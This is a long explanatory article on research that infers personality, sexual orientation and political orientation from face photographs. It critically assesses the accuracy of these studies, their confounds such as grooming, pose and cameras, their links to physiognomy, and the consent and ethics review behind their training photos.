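# Inferring Personality and Other Sensitive Traits from Face Photographs: Privacy, Consent and the Law

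## What does it mean to infer personality from a face?

In 2023 four finance researchers used software to score some 96,000 business-school graduates on five personality traits from their LinkedIn photos. Their paper, *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues, 2025), compares the scores with the graduates' pay and careers. The graduates took no personality test, and the researchers did not need to tell them they were being scored. Firms could score people in the same way without their knowledge or consent, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Your Face Predict Your Salary*.

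Trait inference means predicting a lasting characteristic of a person, such as personality or political orientation, from a face image. It differs from two better-known technologies that also use face images. Face recognition matches a face image to a known person, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. Emotion recognition predicts a passing feeling, such as anger or joy, from a face, voice or body. A trait is supposed to last, so someone who scowls in one photo may still have an agreeable personality. The distinction between traits and emotions is older than computers. Physiognomy is the old practice of reading character from the shape of the face, and the German physicist Georg Christoph Lichtenberg, who thought little of it, defined it in 1778 as "exclusive of all temporary signs of emotions" (quoted in Andrews, Smart and Birhane, 2024, *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning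 and its ethical repercussions*).

### The five scores

The five numbers stand for the Big Five, the standard model of personality in psychology. Jacques Junior, Güçlütürk and colleagues (2018), in *First Impressions*, describe each trait as a contrast:

| Trait | High scores | Low scores |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | imagination, curiosity, creativity | shallowness, imperceptiveness |
| Conscientiousness | organisation, thoroughness, reliability | carelessness, negligence |
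| Extraversion | talkativeness, assertiveness, activity | silence, passivity, reserve |
| Agreeableness | kindness, trust, warmth | hostility, selfishness, distrust |
| Neuroticism | anxiety, moodiness, instability | emotional stability |

Psychologists mostly measure these traits by asking people about themselves. The questionnaire in EMERGE's *Big Five Inventory-2* has 60 items that complete the sentence "I am someone who...", such as "Is outgoing, sociable" and "Tends to be disorganized". Respondents give each item a number to show how much they agree. Researchers then reverse the scores for items that point the other way (being disorganised counts against conscientiousness) and average the scores for each trait. Much shorter versions exist, such as the 15-item one that researchers adapted to 29 countries for the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills (Rammstedt, 2025).

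The result is self-reported personality, a position on a scale with no natural zero or pass mark. The photo scores in the LinkedIn study work the same way. They run from 0 to 1, with an average of around 0.5 and a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of around 0.1. A graduate who scores 0.6 for conscientiousness is therefore about one standard deviation above the sample average, which does not mean they have a 60% chance of being conscientious.

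A well-known weakness of questionnaires is that people can flatter themselves. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *AVI-Personality*, worry about this most for job applicants, who have an obvious motive. A deeper complaint is that trait models only describe people and correspond to nothing real in them. Against that, Jacques Junior and colleagues cite decades of research that has repeatedly found the same traits across situations and cultures.

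### How software learns to produce them

The software behind the LinkedIn scores is an updated version of software that Kachur, Osin and colleagues built with Russian-speaking volunteers and described in *Assessing the Big Five personality traits using real-life static facial images* (2020). It consists of neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers. It takes the brightness values of a picture, multiplies and adds them in successive layers, and produces a prediction. Developers train the network on examples rather than writing rules about what, say, a broad jaw means. They assemble a large collection of examples, called a training set, and label each one with the answer they want the network to give. A training program compares the network's prediction with the label, adjusts the numbers to reduce the error slightly, and repeats this many times.

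Here the labels were questionnaire scores. Volunteers answered 75 Big Five items and uploaded photos of themselves, and after screening the team had 12,447 people and 31,367 photos. They trained the network on about 90% of this data and kept the rest as a test set. A network can memorise its training examples, so testing it on unfamiliar faces is the only way to tell whether it has learned anything general.

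There are in fact two networks in a row, and the first has nothing to do with personality. The team trained it on roughly two million photos from internet search engines to turn any face into a list of 128 numbers, in such a way that two photos of the same person give nearly the same list. Such a list is a face embedding. If $a$ and $b$ are the embeddings of two photos, the distance between them is

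$$d(a,b)=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{128}(a_i-b_i)^2}$$

and Kachur and colleagues set 0.40 as the threshold for the same person. Up to this point the system does the work of face recognition. The second network takes the 128 numbers and returns the five trait scores (which match the questionnaires only loosely). Even emotion recognition has a part in it, since the team used a Microsoft service to rate how neutral each expression was and threw out the expressive photos.

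The three tasks have different aims but can share most of the same technology. An organisation that stores face embeddings to check identities already holds the kind of input that somebody could use to train a network to guess personality.

### Whose opinion is the label?

Kachur and colleagues got their labels from the people in the photos. Much of the field instead asks strangers what the person in a picture or video clip seems to be like. In *An Open-source Benchmark of Deep Learning Models*, Liao, Song and Gunes (2022) separate the task of predicting self-reported personality from that of predicting apparent personality, which is the impression that outside observers form. They note that most existing systems try to predict apparent personality. This is probably partly because strangers can label a photo without any help from the person in it.

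Jacques Junior and colleagues express the difference in two formulas. Behaviour depends on the person and the situation, $B=f(P,S)$, while apparent personality also depends on the observer, $A=f(P,S,O)$. A change of observers can therefore change the score even if the person in the photo stays the same. Researchers grade a model of apparent personality by how closely it agrees with the observers. If the observers share a prejudice about heavy eyebrows, a network scores well by reproducing it, so the network could be very accurate by that standard and still misjudge everyone's actual personality.

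In practice, people's own personality scores differ from other people's ratings of them. Kachur and colleagues cite pooled estimates of the correlation (r) between the two, where r runs from -1 to 1 and zero means no linear relation. The estimates range from 0.30 to 0.49 for close relatives and colleagues, and from -0.01 to 0.29 for strangers. At the bottom of the range for strangers, their ratings have essentially no linear relation to how people describe themselves.

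Labels can be even further removed from the person they describe. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing You at First Glance*, trained a network to sort faces into the sixteen types of the Myers-Briggs scheme (MBTI), a popular alternative to the Big Five. Their training photos show 3,092 people, mostly celebrities, and the labels come from votes in a public database of personality types. A person with a 95-to-5 vote counts for more in training than one with a 55-to-45 vote. Chen and colleagues say explicitly that they model first impressions from the face, not intrinsic personality. But the labels may reflect more than the face, since people who vote on a film star's type presumably also have interviews and film roles in mind.

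Some researchers call self-reported personality "true" or "real" personality. That seems too strong, since people may describe themselves inaccurately on a form. Rather than rely on self-reports alone, Zhang and colleagues had 646 people fill in a 100-item questionnaire and answer interview questions on video, which trained psychologists then rated. Few datasets include both kinds of label. A vendor's claim that its software reads personality means little until the vendor says who supplied the labels.

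### Physiognomy and its return

The belief that faces show character is ancient. Andrews and colleagues trace the practice of reading faces, known as physiognomy, back to Mesopotamia, where the Babylonians took facial features as omens of how a life would go. Aristotle practiced it too. The main objection to it is also ancient. The Greek physician Galen complained that physiognomists would call a man with a hairy chest hot-tempered but never give a cause.

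In the late 1700s the Swiss theologian Johann Caspar Lavater turned physiognomy into a craze. Illustrated guidebooks matched facial features to the character traits they supposedly revealed, and Lavater taught that people are handsome in proportion as they are morally good. Lichtenberg responded by asking whether, if a flat nose means *schadenfreude*, a man will start to feel it when someone presses his nose flat. Physiognomy remained popular despite the mockery. Decades later Charles Darwin almost lost his place on the Beagle because the captain distrusted the shape of his nose, a story retold in Scientific American's *Can We Read a Person's Character from Facial Images?*.

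Officials and race theorists later took up physiognomy. The Italian criminologist Cesare Lombroso believed that a "born criminal type" could be identified by anomalies in facial structure. Jaeger, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive Thinking is Associated with Stronger Belief in Physiognomy*, describe how British authorities encouraged teachers to pick out "feeble-minded" children by their looks, with prompts such as whether a child appeared "stupid or bright". Eugenicists, including Francis Galton, documented racial differences in appearance to try to prove that some groups were inferior, and Nazi Germany used the supposed facial features of Jewish and Black people for the same purpose. Andrews and colleagues argue that physiognomic reasoning helped to legitimise slavery, forced sterilisation and genocide.

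Physiognomy lost its scientific standing in the 20th century. Psychologists systematically tested the claimed links between features and traits and found no support for many of them, and the public turned away from the subject after the fall of the Nazi regime. Academics now widely regard physiognomy as pseudoscience.

Machine learning revived the question in the 2010s. Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained models on ID photos of Chinese citizens to predict who was a criminal. Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski tried to predict sexual orientation from dating-site photos. Their work set off a public outcry, which Undark's *Facing Facts* (2017) covers. Others have tried to infer political orientation, mental illness, autism, drug addiction and lying. Andrews and colleagues found a product for defence contractors that its makers advertise as detecting paedophilia, terrorism and bingo playing.

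Agüera y Arcas, Mitchell and Todorov quickly connected the new criminality papers to scientific racism in *Physiognomy's New Clothes*. Stark and Hutson called the revival of physiognomy "physiognomic artificial intelligence" in their paper of that name. Their definition, which appears in *Facing Identity* (2024), covers any software that infers or ranks people's character, capabilities or future prospects from their physical or behavioural characteristics.

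Researchers who build these systems distinguish their work from Lavater's. Kachur and colleagues accept that the isolated features the old physiognomists relied on have weak, contradictory or non-existent links to personality, and propose analysing the whole face instead. They also suggest causes, which Galen had found missing from physiognomy. Genes and hormones may shape both face and temperament, habitual expressions may change the skin and muscles, and other people's reactions to a face may change how its owner behaves. These are fair reasons to look for a link. But better-than-chance predictions do not establish which of these causes, if any, is responsible, and Andrews and colleagues object that researchers keep treating a model's accuracy as evidence for a shared biological cause.

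### How many people still believe it

Belief in physiognomy has remained common outside academia. Jaeger and colleagues asked a representative sample of 2,624 Dutch people to imagine a stranger's passport photo and rate three statements from 1 to 7, including that they could learn something about a person's personality just from the face. 52% scored above the midpoint. In smaller samples, the share was 48% among British participants, 44% among Nigerians and 55% among Dutch psychology students. Education and income made no detectable difference in the representative sample.

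Belief in physiognomy looks common but fairly weakly held. The average Dutch score was 4.17, barely above the neutral 4, and anyone whose three answers averaged slightly more than 4 counts as a believer. The statement about learning "something" from a face is also a mild one. Saying that half of people believe in physiognomy would therefore overstate the result a little.

People who said they rely on their intuitions believed more strongly that faces reveal character, with correlations of 0.41 in the British sample, 0.35 in the Nigerian sample and 0.41 among the Dutch students. The British participants also took a test of whether people override a tempting wrong answer, but Jaeger and colleagues found no significant link between their results and this belief. When the Dutch students judged the trustworthiness of 20 strangers from photos with neutral expressions, stronger believers were more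 confident in their judgments, although earlier research found that such impressions have little to no accuracy. Jaeger and colleagues also cite earlier work by Madan and colleagues, in which stronger believers gave more support to facial profiling algorithms in hiring and policing.

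## How does a model turn a photo into a trait score, and how accurate is it?

Strangers' ratings of someone's personality match that person's own questionnaire answers poorly or not at all, so software can outperform strangers without being very accurate. In a 2020 study, Kachur and colleagues claim that their software, the forerunner of the LinkedIn software, does better than strangers.

### From 25,202 volunteers to ten correlations

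The team recruited Russian-speaking adults through advertisements on social networks, and 25,202 people sent in questionnaires and 77,346 photos. They dropped 3,035 people who had left the questionnaire incomplete, 329 who had given the same answer to every item, and 1,416 who had repeated an answer more than ten times in a row. To catch people who clicked at random, they generated random answers, fitted a model to distinguish these from real ones, and removed another 1,618 people whose answers the model classed as random.

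The photos went through a similar screening. Software removed pictures with no face or several faces, a separate network identified people who had uploaded photos of celebrities, and team members checked the rest for doctored images and half-covered faces. The head could be turned or tilted sideways by up to 30 degrees, and tilted up or down by up to 15. This left a final sample of 12,447 people, about half of those who had volunteered.

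Each surviving photo became a greyscale square of 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 brightness values, with the pupils always in the same place. The first network, which computes the face embedding, is a ResNet. In this common design, each block of layers adds a correction to its input, which makes very deep networks easier to train. The second network is much simpler. The team trained separate versions for men and women because faces and some traits differ by sex.

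For the test they had kept back 505 men and 740 women. They averaged the predictions for all of a person's photos and correlated the results with the questionnaire scores:

| Trait | r, men | r, women |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Neuroticism | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Agreeableness | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Extraversion | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Openness | 0.19 | 0.14 |

The mean is 0.243. None of the ten appears to be due to chance. Even the weakest, for women's openness, has a 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.21. Predictions of extraversion and neuroticism might have been more accurate if the team had kept the expressive photos, since both traits are closely related to emotion.

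Different photos of the same person also got similar scores. Differences between people accounted for 79% to 88% of the variation in the predictions, and differences between photos of the same person accounted for the rest. Some of the similarity in one person's scores may come from a phone, haircut or setting that the photos share, rather than from the face.

The five predicted scores also correlate with each other differently than the questionnaire scores do. Agreeable men were slightly more open to experience than other men in the questionnaires (r = 0.20), but less open in the predictions (r = -0.32). Among women, the negative correlation between conscientiousness and neuroticism grew from -0.51 in the questionnaires to -0.77 in the predictions. The networks seem to rely on a few broad signals for all five traits. Kachur and colleagues suggest that picture quality could be one such signal.

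The volunteers were mostly Caucasian, and the women averaged 28 years old and the men 33, so the correlations may not hold for people of other ethnicities or ages. The researchers list affiliations with two universities and two companies, Artificial Intelligence LLC (AIPictor) in Moscow and BestFitMe in London. The company ties are a reason to want an independent replication, though they don't make the results wrong. Outsiders can download the test scores and recompute the correlations, but they can't get the photos because the team never asked the volunteers for permission to publish them.

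### What a correlation of 0.243 is worth

One way to picture the number is to take two people at random and ask which of them is more conscientious. Suppose that predicted and questionnaire scores follow a bivariate normal distribution, meaning roughly that both are bell-shaped and a straight line describes the relation between them. The chance that the photo scores put the two people in the right order is then

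$$P=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

For r = 0.243, the second term is 0.078, so the software orders about 58% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% by chance. It orders 62% correctly for men's conscientiousness, its best result, and 54% for women's openness.

Now suppose an employer has 1,000 applicants and wants the 200 most conscientious. Picking 200 at random would catch 40 of them on average. Under the same assumption, picking the 200 with the highest photo scores would catch

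$$1000\times P(X>0.842,\;Y>0.842)\approx 61$$

where X and Y are the predicted and questionnaire scores in standard deviations, and 0.842 is the cut-off for the top fifth. That is half as many again as chance. It also means that 139 of the 200 chosen do not belong in the top fifth, and that 139 people who do belong there lose out. With r = 0.36 the catch rises to about 72.

Kachur and colleagues point out that a cheap, fast method like this is useful to someone making a great many decisions, but they accept that it can hardly replace ordinary personality tests. The score is a weak guide to any one person. If a man's predicted conscientiousness is one standard deviation above average, the best estimate of his questionnaire score is only 0.36 standard deviations above average. The spread around that estimate is 0.93 standard deviations, compared with 1 for an estimate made without a photo.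 He has about a 65% chance of scoring above average.

Kachur and colleagues report that their predictions missed by 0.89 to 1.04 standard deviations on average, depending on the trait and sex, compared with 1.07 to 1.17 for random predictions. But if questionnaire scores are bell-shaped, giving everyone the average score would miss by only about 0.80, which is better than the network did on any trait. The network's errors are this large because the team calculated them after stretching the predictions to spread as widely as the real scores. Multiplying each stretched prediction by r would pull it back towards the average and make the predictions slightly more accurate than giving everyone the average score.

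The claim that the software beats human strangers is probably true of the average stranger. The software's mean of 0.243 is near the top of the range for strangers, which ends at 0.29, so some strangers do better on some traits.

This work dates from 2020, and the team mentions its limited hardware, so stronger networks might get more out of the same pictures. Newer projects have tended to change the task, so it is hard to say whether anyone has improved on the 2020 figures for single photos. *Pose as a Modality* (2025) describes a network that predicts self-reported Big Five scores from interview videos of 287 people, using the face, the whole frame, the body's pose, the voice and the words. Chen and colleagues use face images, but they model first impressions.

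### Testing 349 attributes at once

A researcher who tests one trait and finds nothing may never publish, which makes faces look more revealing than they are. Tkachenko and Jedidi (2023), in *A megastudy on the predictability of personal information from facial images*, tried to avoid this by testing many attributes on the same people and reporting every result. They collected 2,646 photos from 969 members of online survey panels, about three quarters of them women. A 30-to-40-minute questionnaire gave them 349 yes-or-no attributes, from race and religion to a preference for chocolate over strawberry ice cream.

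They graded each prediction by AUC, the chance that the model scores a random person who has the attribute above a random person who lacks it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.0. They trained and tested the model 100 times on different splits of the data, keeping all of each person's photos on the same side of the split. The model beat guessing on 82 of the 349 attributes, or 23%. Their statistical threshold allows for about four of those 82 results to be due to chance.

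Age, gender and race were among the strongest signals, as expected. More surprisingly, the model could also predict from a cropped face whether someone had filled in the survey in the iPhone's Safari browser (AUC 0.84) and whether they preferred an iPhone to a Samsung Galaxy (AUC 0.78). Tkachenko and Jedidi suspect that cameras and their software leave traces in the pixels. Most of the predictable attributes outside the top 20 had an AUC of around 0.6. The 82 predictable attributes included neuroticism and even people's answers to a question about whether a friend may expect you to lie for them in court.

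Many of these predictions may work only because a photo reveals someone's age, gender and race. To check, the two researchers built a model that used only those three facts, as people had stated them in the survey. It predicted 92 attributes better than chance, more than could be predicted from the photos alone. Adding eleven simple face measurements, such as average colour and the ratio of width to height, raised the number to 114, and adding the neural networks' output raised it to 127.

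The 35 extra attributes the photo contributes are a real gain, but the average AUC over all 349 attributes rose only from 0.577 to 0.586. The largest improvements were again for browsers and phones. Among the other attributes, the neural networks' output raised the AUC for being unemployed and looking for work from 0.54 to 0.62, and for smoking too much from 0.52 to 0.59.

A face most likely shows unemployment indirectly. Body fitness is visible in the width of a face, and in this sample it correlated with having a job. Tkachenko and Jedidi think indirect links like this explain most of the unexpected results. They also blocked out parts of the photos to see where accuracy fell, and estimated the average visual imprint of each attribute. The cheeks mattered for fitness, and the beard and jaw area mattered for religiosity, which makes sense because some religions encourage beards.

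They regard their figures as a lower bound because 969 people is a small training set, and other researchers got higher scores for politics and sexual orientation from far larger ones. That seems right for attributes with some visible basis, but it is less clear for the 267 attributes where the model failed, some of which may not be visible in a face.

### The face or the photograph?

If a model can recognise a phone from a selfie, a correct prediction about the owner may not be based on their face. This was already the main point of dispute over Wang and Kosinski's 2018 study of sexual orientation.

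Wang and Kosinski used 35,326 photos from an American dating site, all of white people, and put them through an existing face recognition network. Given one photo of a gay man and one of a straight man, their model correctly picked the gay man 81% of the time. For women, its accuracy was 71%. With five photos per person, accuracy rose to 91% for men and 83% for women, while human judges scored 61% and 54% from single photos. Using only the outline of the face, the model was right 75% of the time for men and 63% for women. Wang and Kosinski argued that grooming can't easily change the outline of a face, and took the result as support for a theory that hormone levels in the womb shape both the face and sexual orientation. In their preprint they called the support "strong". In the published version, as Andrews and colleagues note, they said only that the results were consistent with the theory.

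The percentages refer to pairs in which exactly one person is gay. Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018) argue in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement* that because gay people are a minority, a classifier would have to be far more accurate than this to be useful on the general population. A rough calculation supports their argument. If the scores of gay and straight men are bell-shaped with equal spread, a model that gets 81% of pairs right would classify about 73% of each group correctly. Among 1,000 men of whom 60 are gay, it would flag 44 of the gay men and 251 straight men, so about 15% of those flagged would be gay.

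*Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, by Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell, challenges Wang and Kosinski's explanation of their results. In the average faces that Wang and Kosinski had published, the straight woman seemed to wear eyeshadow and the gay man glasses, so the three asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions. Lesbians did wear much less eyeshadow than straight women. Men attracted to women were 35% more likely than men attracted to men to have a beard, moustache or goatee, and 75% more likely among those under 31, a common age group on dating sites. Wang and Kosinski had suggested that hormones might explain gay men's fainter beards. But the gap vanished among men in their forties. Fashion easily explains that, whereas it is hard to see why a hormonal effect from before birth would produce that pattern.

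They then built a deliberately simple model. Given one lesbian and one straight woman, it labeled the one who wore eyeshadow as straight, and chose at random if both or neither did. It was right 63% of the time. Adding six more questions, including ones about lipstick, hair length and working outdoors, raised its accuracy to 70%, nearly the same as the neural network's 71%.

This is a very good demonstration, but it covers only half the result, because the critics give no matching figure for men, for whom the network scored 81%. It also shows only that grooming could produce the accuracy, not that it did. Their third suggestion, camera angle, had even less evidence. They noticed that straight men's average face looked as if the camera had been slightly below it, with a bigger chin and more visible nostrils, and inferred, without measuring it, that straight men hold their phones lower.

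*A Replication Study* (Leuner, 2019), a master's thesis at the University of Pretoria, tested several of these ideas on 20,910 new dating photos from people of any race or country. The neural network classified sexual orientation correctly 68% of the time for men and 77% for women. Head pose did not correlate with sexual orientation, which counts against the camera angle theory. The models still worked after controlling for glasses and facial hair. They also gave each of the three critics the same label whether he or she was dressed as a gay or a straight stereotype, although this test used only a handful of pictures.

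Leuner also trained a model on photos so blurred that little remained except the main colours of the face and its immediate background. It scored 63% for men and 72% for women, so most of the network's advantage over chance remained without any detail of facial structure. Colour and brightness depend on skin, but also on make-up, lighting, cameras and where people like to take pictures. In Leuner's photos, women were also easier to classify than men, the reverse of Wang and Kosinski's result. This reversal is easier to explain if the signal depends on how people present themselves on a particular site than if it is biological.

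A face recognition network is supposed to discard details such as expression and head angle, but in practice it retains some of them. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite an experiment by Tom White, a researcher in New Zealand, with the network that Wang and Kosinski had used. White could tell a happy expression from a neutral one 92% of the time using only the network's output, and could pick out heads turned to the right without error in 576 images. Kachur and colleagues base their networks on the same idea, and concede that make-up, angle and slight expressions cannot be separated from the face in their data.

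### Political orientation

*Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images* (Kosinski, 2021) used photos of 1,085,795 Facebook and dating-site users in the United States, Canada and Britain to predict political orientation. An existing network turned each face into 2,048 numbers, and a standard statistical model learned to separate liberals from conservatives using those numbers. Given one liberal and one conservative from the American dating site, the model identified the conservative 72% of the time. People are right about 55% of the time in similar tasks, and predictions from a 100-item personality questionnaire were right 66% of the time among the Facebook users.

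Some of that accuracy came from demographics, since white people, older people and men lean conservative in the United States. But when Kosinski compared only people of the same gender and ethnicity who were within a year of each other in age, accuracy was still 69%. The model trained on the American dating site was also right on 71% of Facebook pairs, so its accuracy did not depend only on the quirks of one website. However, the study left out about half of the dating site's users, who had called themselves centrists, picked some other label or said they did not know, and this made the task easier than classifying everyone.

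Head orientation alone predicted political orientation with 58% accuracy, and facial expression alone with 57%. Liberals tended to face the camera more directly. Glasses and facial hair were nearly useless. Together, these cues gave 59%, far below the 73% that the full model reached on the same Facebook photos. Kosinski does not attribute the difference to bone structure, and accepts that better measurements of expression, pose and grooming might account for all of it.

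Rasmussen, Ludeke and Klemmensen (2023), in *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs*, show how easily something other than the face can influence a prediction. They trained networks to predict ideology from photos of about 3,300 candidates in Danish local elections. They made the photos greyscale, because the Danish left uses red and the right uses blue, and cropped them tightly around the face. Heat maps showed that shirt collars still influenced the predictions for men. After a second, tighter crop, accuracy for men fell from 65% to 61%, the same as for women. On members of the Danish parliament, accuracy was 61% for women and 57% for men.

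Faces that the networks classified as right-wing tended to look happier (r = 0.17 for men and 0.15 for women), and women classified as right-wing also tended to have higher attractiveness scores (r = 0.11). Face width, a popular measure of masculinity, was not linked to the predictions. Politicians choose whether to smile in campaign photos, and those on the left and right may have different reasons for doing so.

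In 2024, Kosinski, Wang and Poruz Khambatta controlled for grooming, posture and expression in the photos and found a correlation of 0.22 between predicted and actual political orientation. By the formula above, that would put about 57% of random pairs in the right order. This is clearly a weak result, though it is not directly comparable with the earlier 72%, which came from a much larger sample without centrists.

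Andrews and colleagues doubt even this remainder. The areas that mattered most were the eyebrows, nostrils, outer lip and edge of the jaw, whose apparent shape changes most when a head tips forward. The researchers had told their student participants to hold the chin at a right angle to the body, which most people can't do precisely. Andrews and colleagues recommend a bite bar, which clamps the jaw in place. Their objection is good and their explanation plausible, but nobody has yet shown that liberal students tip their heads forward more.

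### Does accuracy confirm a cause?

Because so many explanations are plausible, Andrews and colleagues refuse to treat accuracy as evidence for a biological cause. They accept that these models find real patterns that hold up on new photos. But all data contain patterns, some from the world and some from how researchers collected and labelled the data. Any pattern has several possible causes, and a model that uses it will be equally accurate whichever cause is the real one.

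A classifier can score well by detecting differences between sets of photos that have nothing to do with the trait. Wu and Zhang's criminality detector was right 89.5% of the time on a set of fewer than 2,000 ID photos. In the few photos they printed, the criminals were older, glum and in black T-shirts, while the law-abiding men smiled and wore white collars and jackets. Another team reported the same accuracy for sorting faces into normal, autistic, criminal and drug-addicted. Andrews and colleagues think those photos very probably came from web searches for those words. A search for "criminal" mostly returns mugshots, and the "autistic" people in the sample pictures all appear to have chromosomal disorders such as Down syndrome, so the 89.5% is not evidence that autism shows in the face.

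*The Return of Pseudosciences in Artificial Intelligence* (Sublime, 2024) extends the complaint to deep learning in general. A doctor chooses the next test knowing that diseases cause symptoms, whereas a network learns only which symptoms go with which diagnosis. The network would therefore use a symptom that has nothing to do with the disease in the same way as any other.

The core of this argument is right, but Andrews and colleagues go too far when they write that only controlled, experimental, biological evidence can support a mechanism. We can learn little about causes from a single accuracy figure, but quite a lot from a change in accuracy. The Danish accuracy figure for men fell when the collars were removed, so collars had contributed. Blurring the dating photos lowered accuracy by only about five points, so most of the signal did not depend on fine detail. In an early study that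 Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite, people could identify gay men 58% of the time from self-posted photos, but only 52% of the time from photos posted by friends. These comparisons all bear on the cause, though none of them is biological. Andrews and colleagues themselves observe that astronomers learned the laws of gravity without experimenting on planets, but they answer that a human life is far messier than a solar system. That is a reason to demand many such comparisons before believing in a mechanism, but it does not make the comparisons worthless.

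Andrews and colleagues are also a little unfair to Kachur and colleagues. They say the Kachur team saw "a potential biological basis" for the link between faces and personality. In the original, those words refer to a hypothetical general factor behind all five traits, and the next sentence offers picture quality as another explanation. The Kachur team also says it cannot attribute the whole result to the shape of the face. The criticism fits Wang and Kosinski's preprint much better.

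Kosinski argues that the cause hardly matters to someone who wants to keep a trait private, because people cannot keep up a different expression or head angle in every photo, and if they did, the software would soon learn to use something else. Rasmussen and colleagues are more hopeful and want researchers to identify the cues so that people can protect themselves. Whether people can do so depends largely on whether the cues are things a job applicant can change, such as a shirt, or fixed features, such as the jaw.

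## Did the people in the training photos agree?

Trait inference usually depends on two collections of photos, one labelled with traits and a much larger one used to train the face-embedding network. In the best-known studies, some of the people in the labelled photos had agreed to take part, but there is no sign that anyone in the larger collections had.

### Who agreed to what

Kachur and colleagues handled consent fairly well for the labelled photos. Their volunteers gave informed consent for research use of their pictures and received a free personality report. The team published only composite faces, each blended from the photos of 100 people. But it trained its embedding network on two million photos found through search-engine queries such as "face photo". These outnumber the volunteers' photos by more than 60 to 1, and the team's ethics statement covers only the volunteers.

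For *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation* (2018), Wang and Kosinski started with 130,741 public dating-site photos. They kept about a quarter of them, showing 14,776 people, according to KQED's *Study Claiming AI Can Detect Sexual Orientation Cleared for Publication*. These people had already stated their orientation on the site, so the study did not out them. But they had only posted a dating profile, and the study used their faces to build a model that guesses the orientation of people who may have told nobody.

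Kosinski's 2021 study of political orientation is harder to judge. It included 977,777 users of a dating site, about nine in ten of the people studied, and the site itself supplied their photos and political views in 2017. Kosinski does not name the site, and he slightly altered the wording of its answer options so that readers could not identify it. The site's terms may have allowed the transfer, but users who don't know which site it was can't tell whether he used their photos, let alone object.

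The other 108,018 were Facebook users who filled in a personality questionnaire between 2007 and 2012 and consented to research use of their data. Neural networks became the mainstream method of face recognition only after 2014, so someone who agreed in 2007 could hardly have foreseen that researchers would use one to predict their politics from their profile picture. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) calls this the "temporality problem", because people consent at one moment to uses of their data that have no fixed end. Kosinski illustrated his method with a photo of a professional model who had consented to its publication.

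Tkachenko and Jedidi asked for broader consent than any of the others, and their participants agreed to the release of their data, including their faces. But in the larger of their two survey panels, more than a quarter of the otherwise complete questionnaires came with unusable pictures, such as photos of celebrities or random objects. Some of these probably came from bots and some from people who did not want to share photos of their faces.

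Even this study relied on photos of people who had not agreed. One of its two networks had been pre-trained on VGGFace2, a set of more than 3.3 million face images that Kosinski had also used. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan report in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* that the creators of VGGFace2 withdrew it after an investigation raised concerns about how they had collected the photos. The withdrawal came at least two years before Tkachenko and Jedidi published their study.

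### Old photos, new questions

In the 1990s, researchers who needed face photographs generally had to take them. The US Department of Defense and NIST, the American standards institute, spent $6.5 million on FERET, a face recognition dataset photographed in 15 sessions between 1993 and 1996. In *About Face*, Raji and Fried (2021) surveyed 133 face datasets and found that papers from this period often recorded the informed consent of the people photographed. Obtaining consent was manageable at FERET's size of 1,199 people.

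Almost two decades later, for *Face-Based Automatic Personality Perception*, Al Moubayed, Vazquez-Alvarez and colleagues paid 11 judges to rate the personalities of 829 people from their FERET portraits. The judges scored each face on ten statements, including "I see this person as someone who is lazy", and the researchers trained a model to predict the average scores. The people in the portraits had posed for research on face recognition. Al Moubayed and colleagues do not mention going back to ask whether they minded having their personalities rated, and many would have been hard to find by then. Agreeing to be in a dataset does not mean agreeing to every possible use of it. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) makes this point and urges creators to tell people what the dataset is for.

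The web then let researchers collect photos without asking the people in them. In 2007, Labeled Faces in the Wild gathered over 13,000 images online, and many others copied the approach. New face datasets averaged about 46,000 images between 2007 and 2014, and 2.6 million after that. Raji and Fried accept that web photos gave researchers more varied faces at much lower cost, but say that getting consent became unmanageable. One team searched Google Images for words such as "baby" and "teenager" to add children to a dataset made up mainly of adults.

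The BrainWash cafe in San Francisco streamed security-style video of its room live on the internet, and Stanford researchers collected the footage to train software that picks people out of crowds. The Stanford Daily's *As facial recognition draws scrutiny nationwide, Stanford research raises questions* (2020) describes surviving clips of customers ordering coffee and muffins, apparently unaware that they were being recorded.

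ChaLearn First Impressions, a popular training set for apparent personality, consists of short clips from YouTube videos, labelled by paid raters. The people in the clips differ from the cafe's customers because YouTube videos are often meant for an audience, but someone who posts one has not asked for a personality rating. Pacific Standard's *The Tricky Ethics of Using YouTube Videos for Academic Research* found no single rule for when researchers may use such material.

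### How public photos get through ethics review

University research on people normally needs approval from an ethics committee, known in the United States as an institutional review board (IRB). The main American rules, known as the Common Rule, apply mostly to researchers who interact with people or handle identifiable private information. Using a photo that anyone can view online seems to involve neither. Under these rules, boards also should not count the long-range effects of applying a study's findings among its risks, so their reviews leave out much of what worries people about trait inference.

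Researchers often collect images of people without consent, mainly because review systems class public data as "minimal risk", according to *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation* (2023). Some large collections are never reviewed. *Large image datasets* (2020) gives the example of a set of 79 million web images gathered without consent or approval from an institutional review board. The set's creators noted that 23% of the images, which is about 18 million, had people in them.

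Ethics boards did, however, approve the trait studies by Kachur and colleagues, Wang and Kosinski, Kosinski alone, and Tkachenko and Jedidi. These teams had very different kinds of consent, so approval is weak evidence that the people in the photos agreed. When Wang and Kosinski's paper caused an outcry in 2017, the American Psychological Association, which publishes the journal, did an extra check of the Stanford board's vetting and cleared the paper within days, KQED reported.

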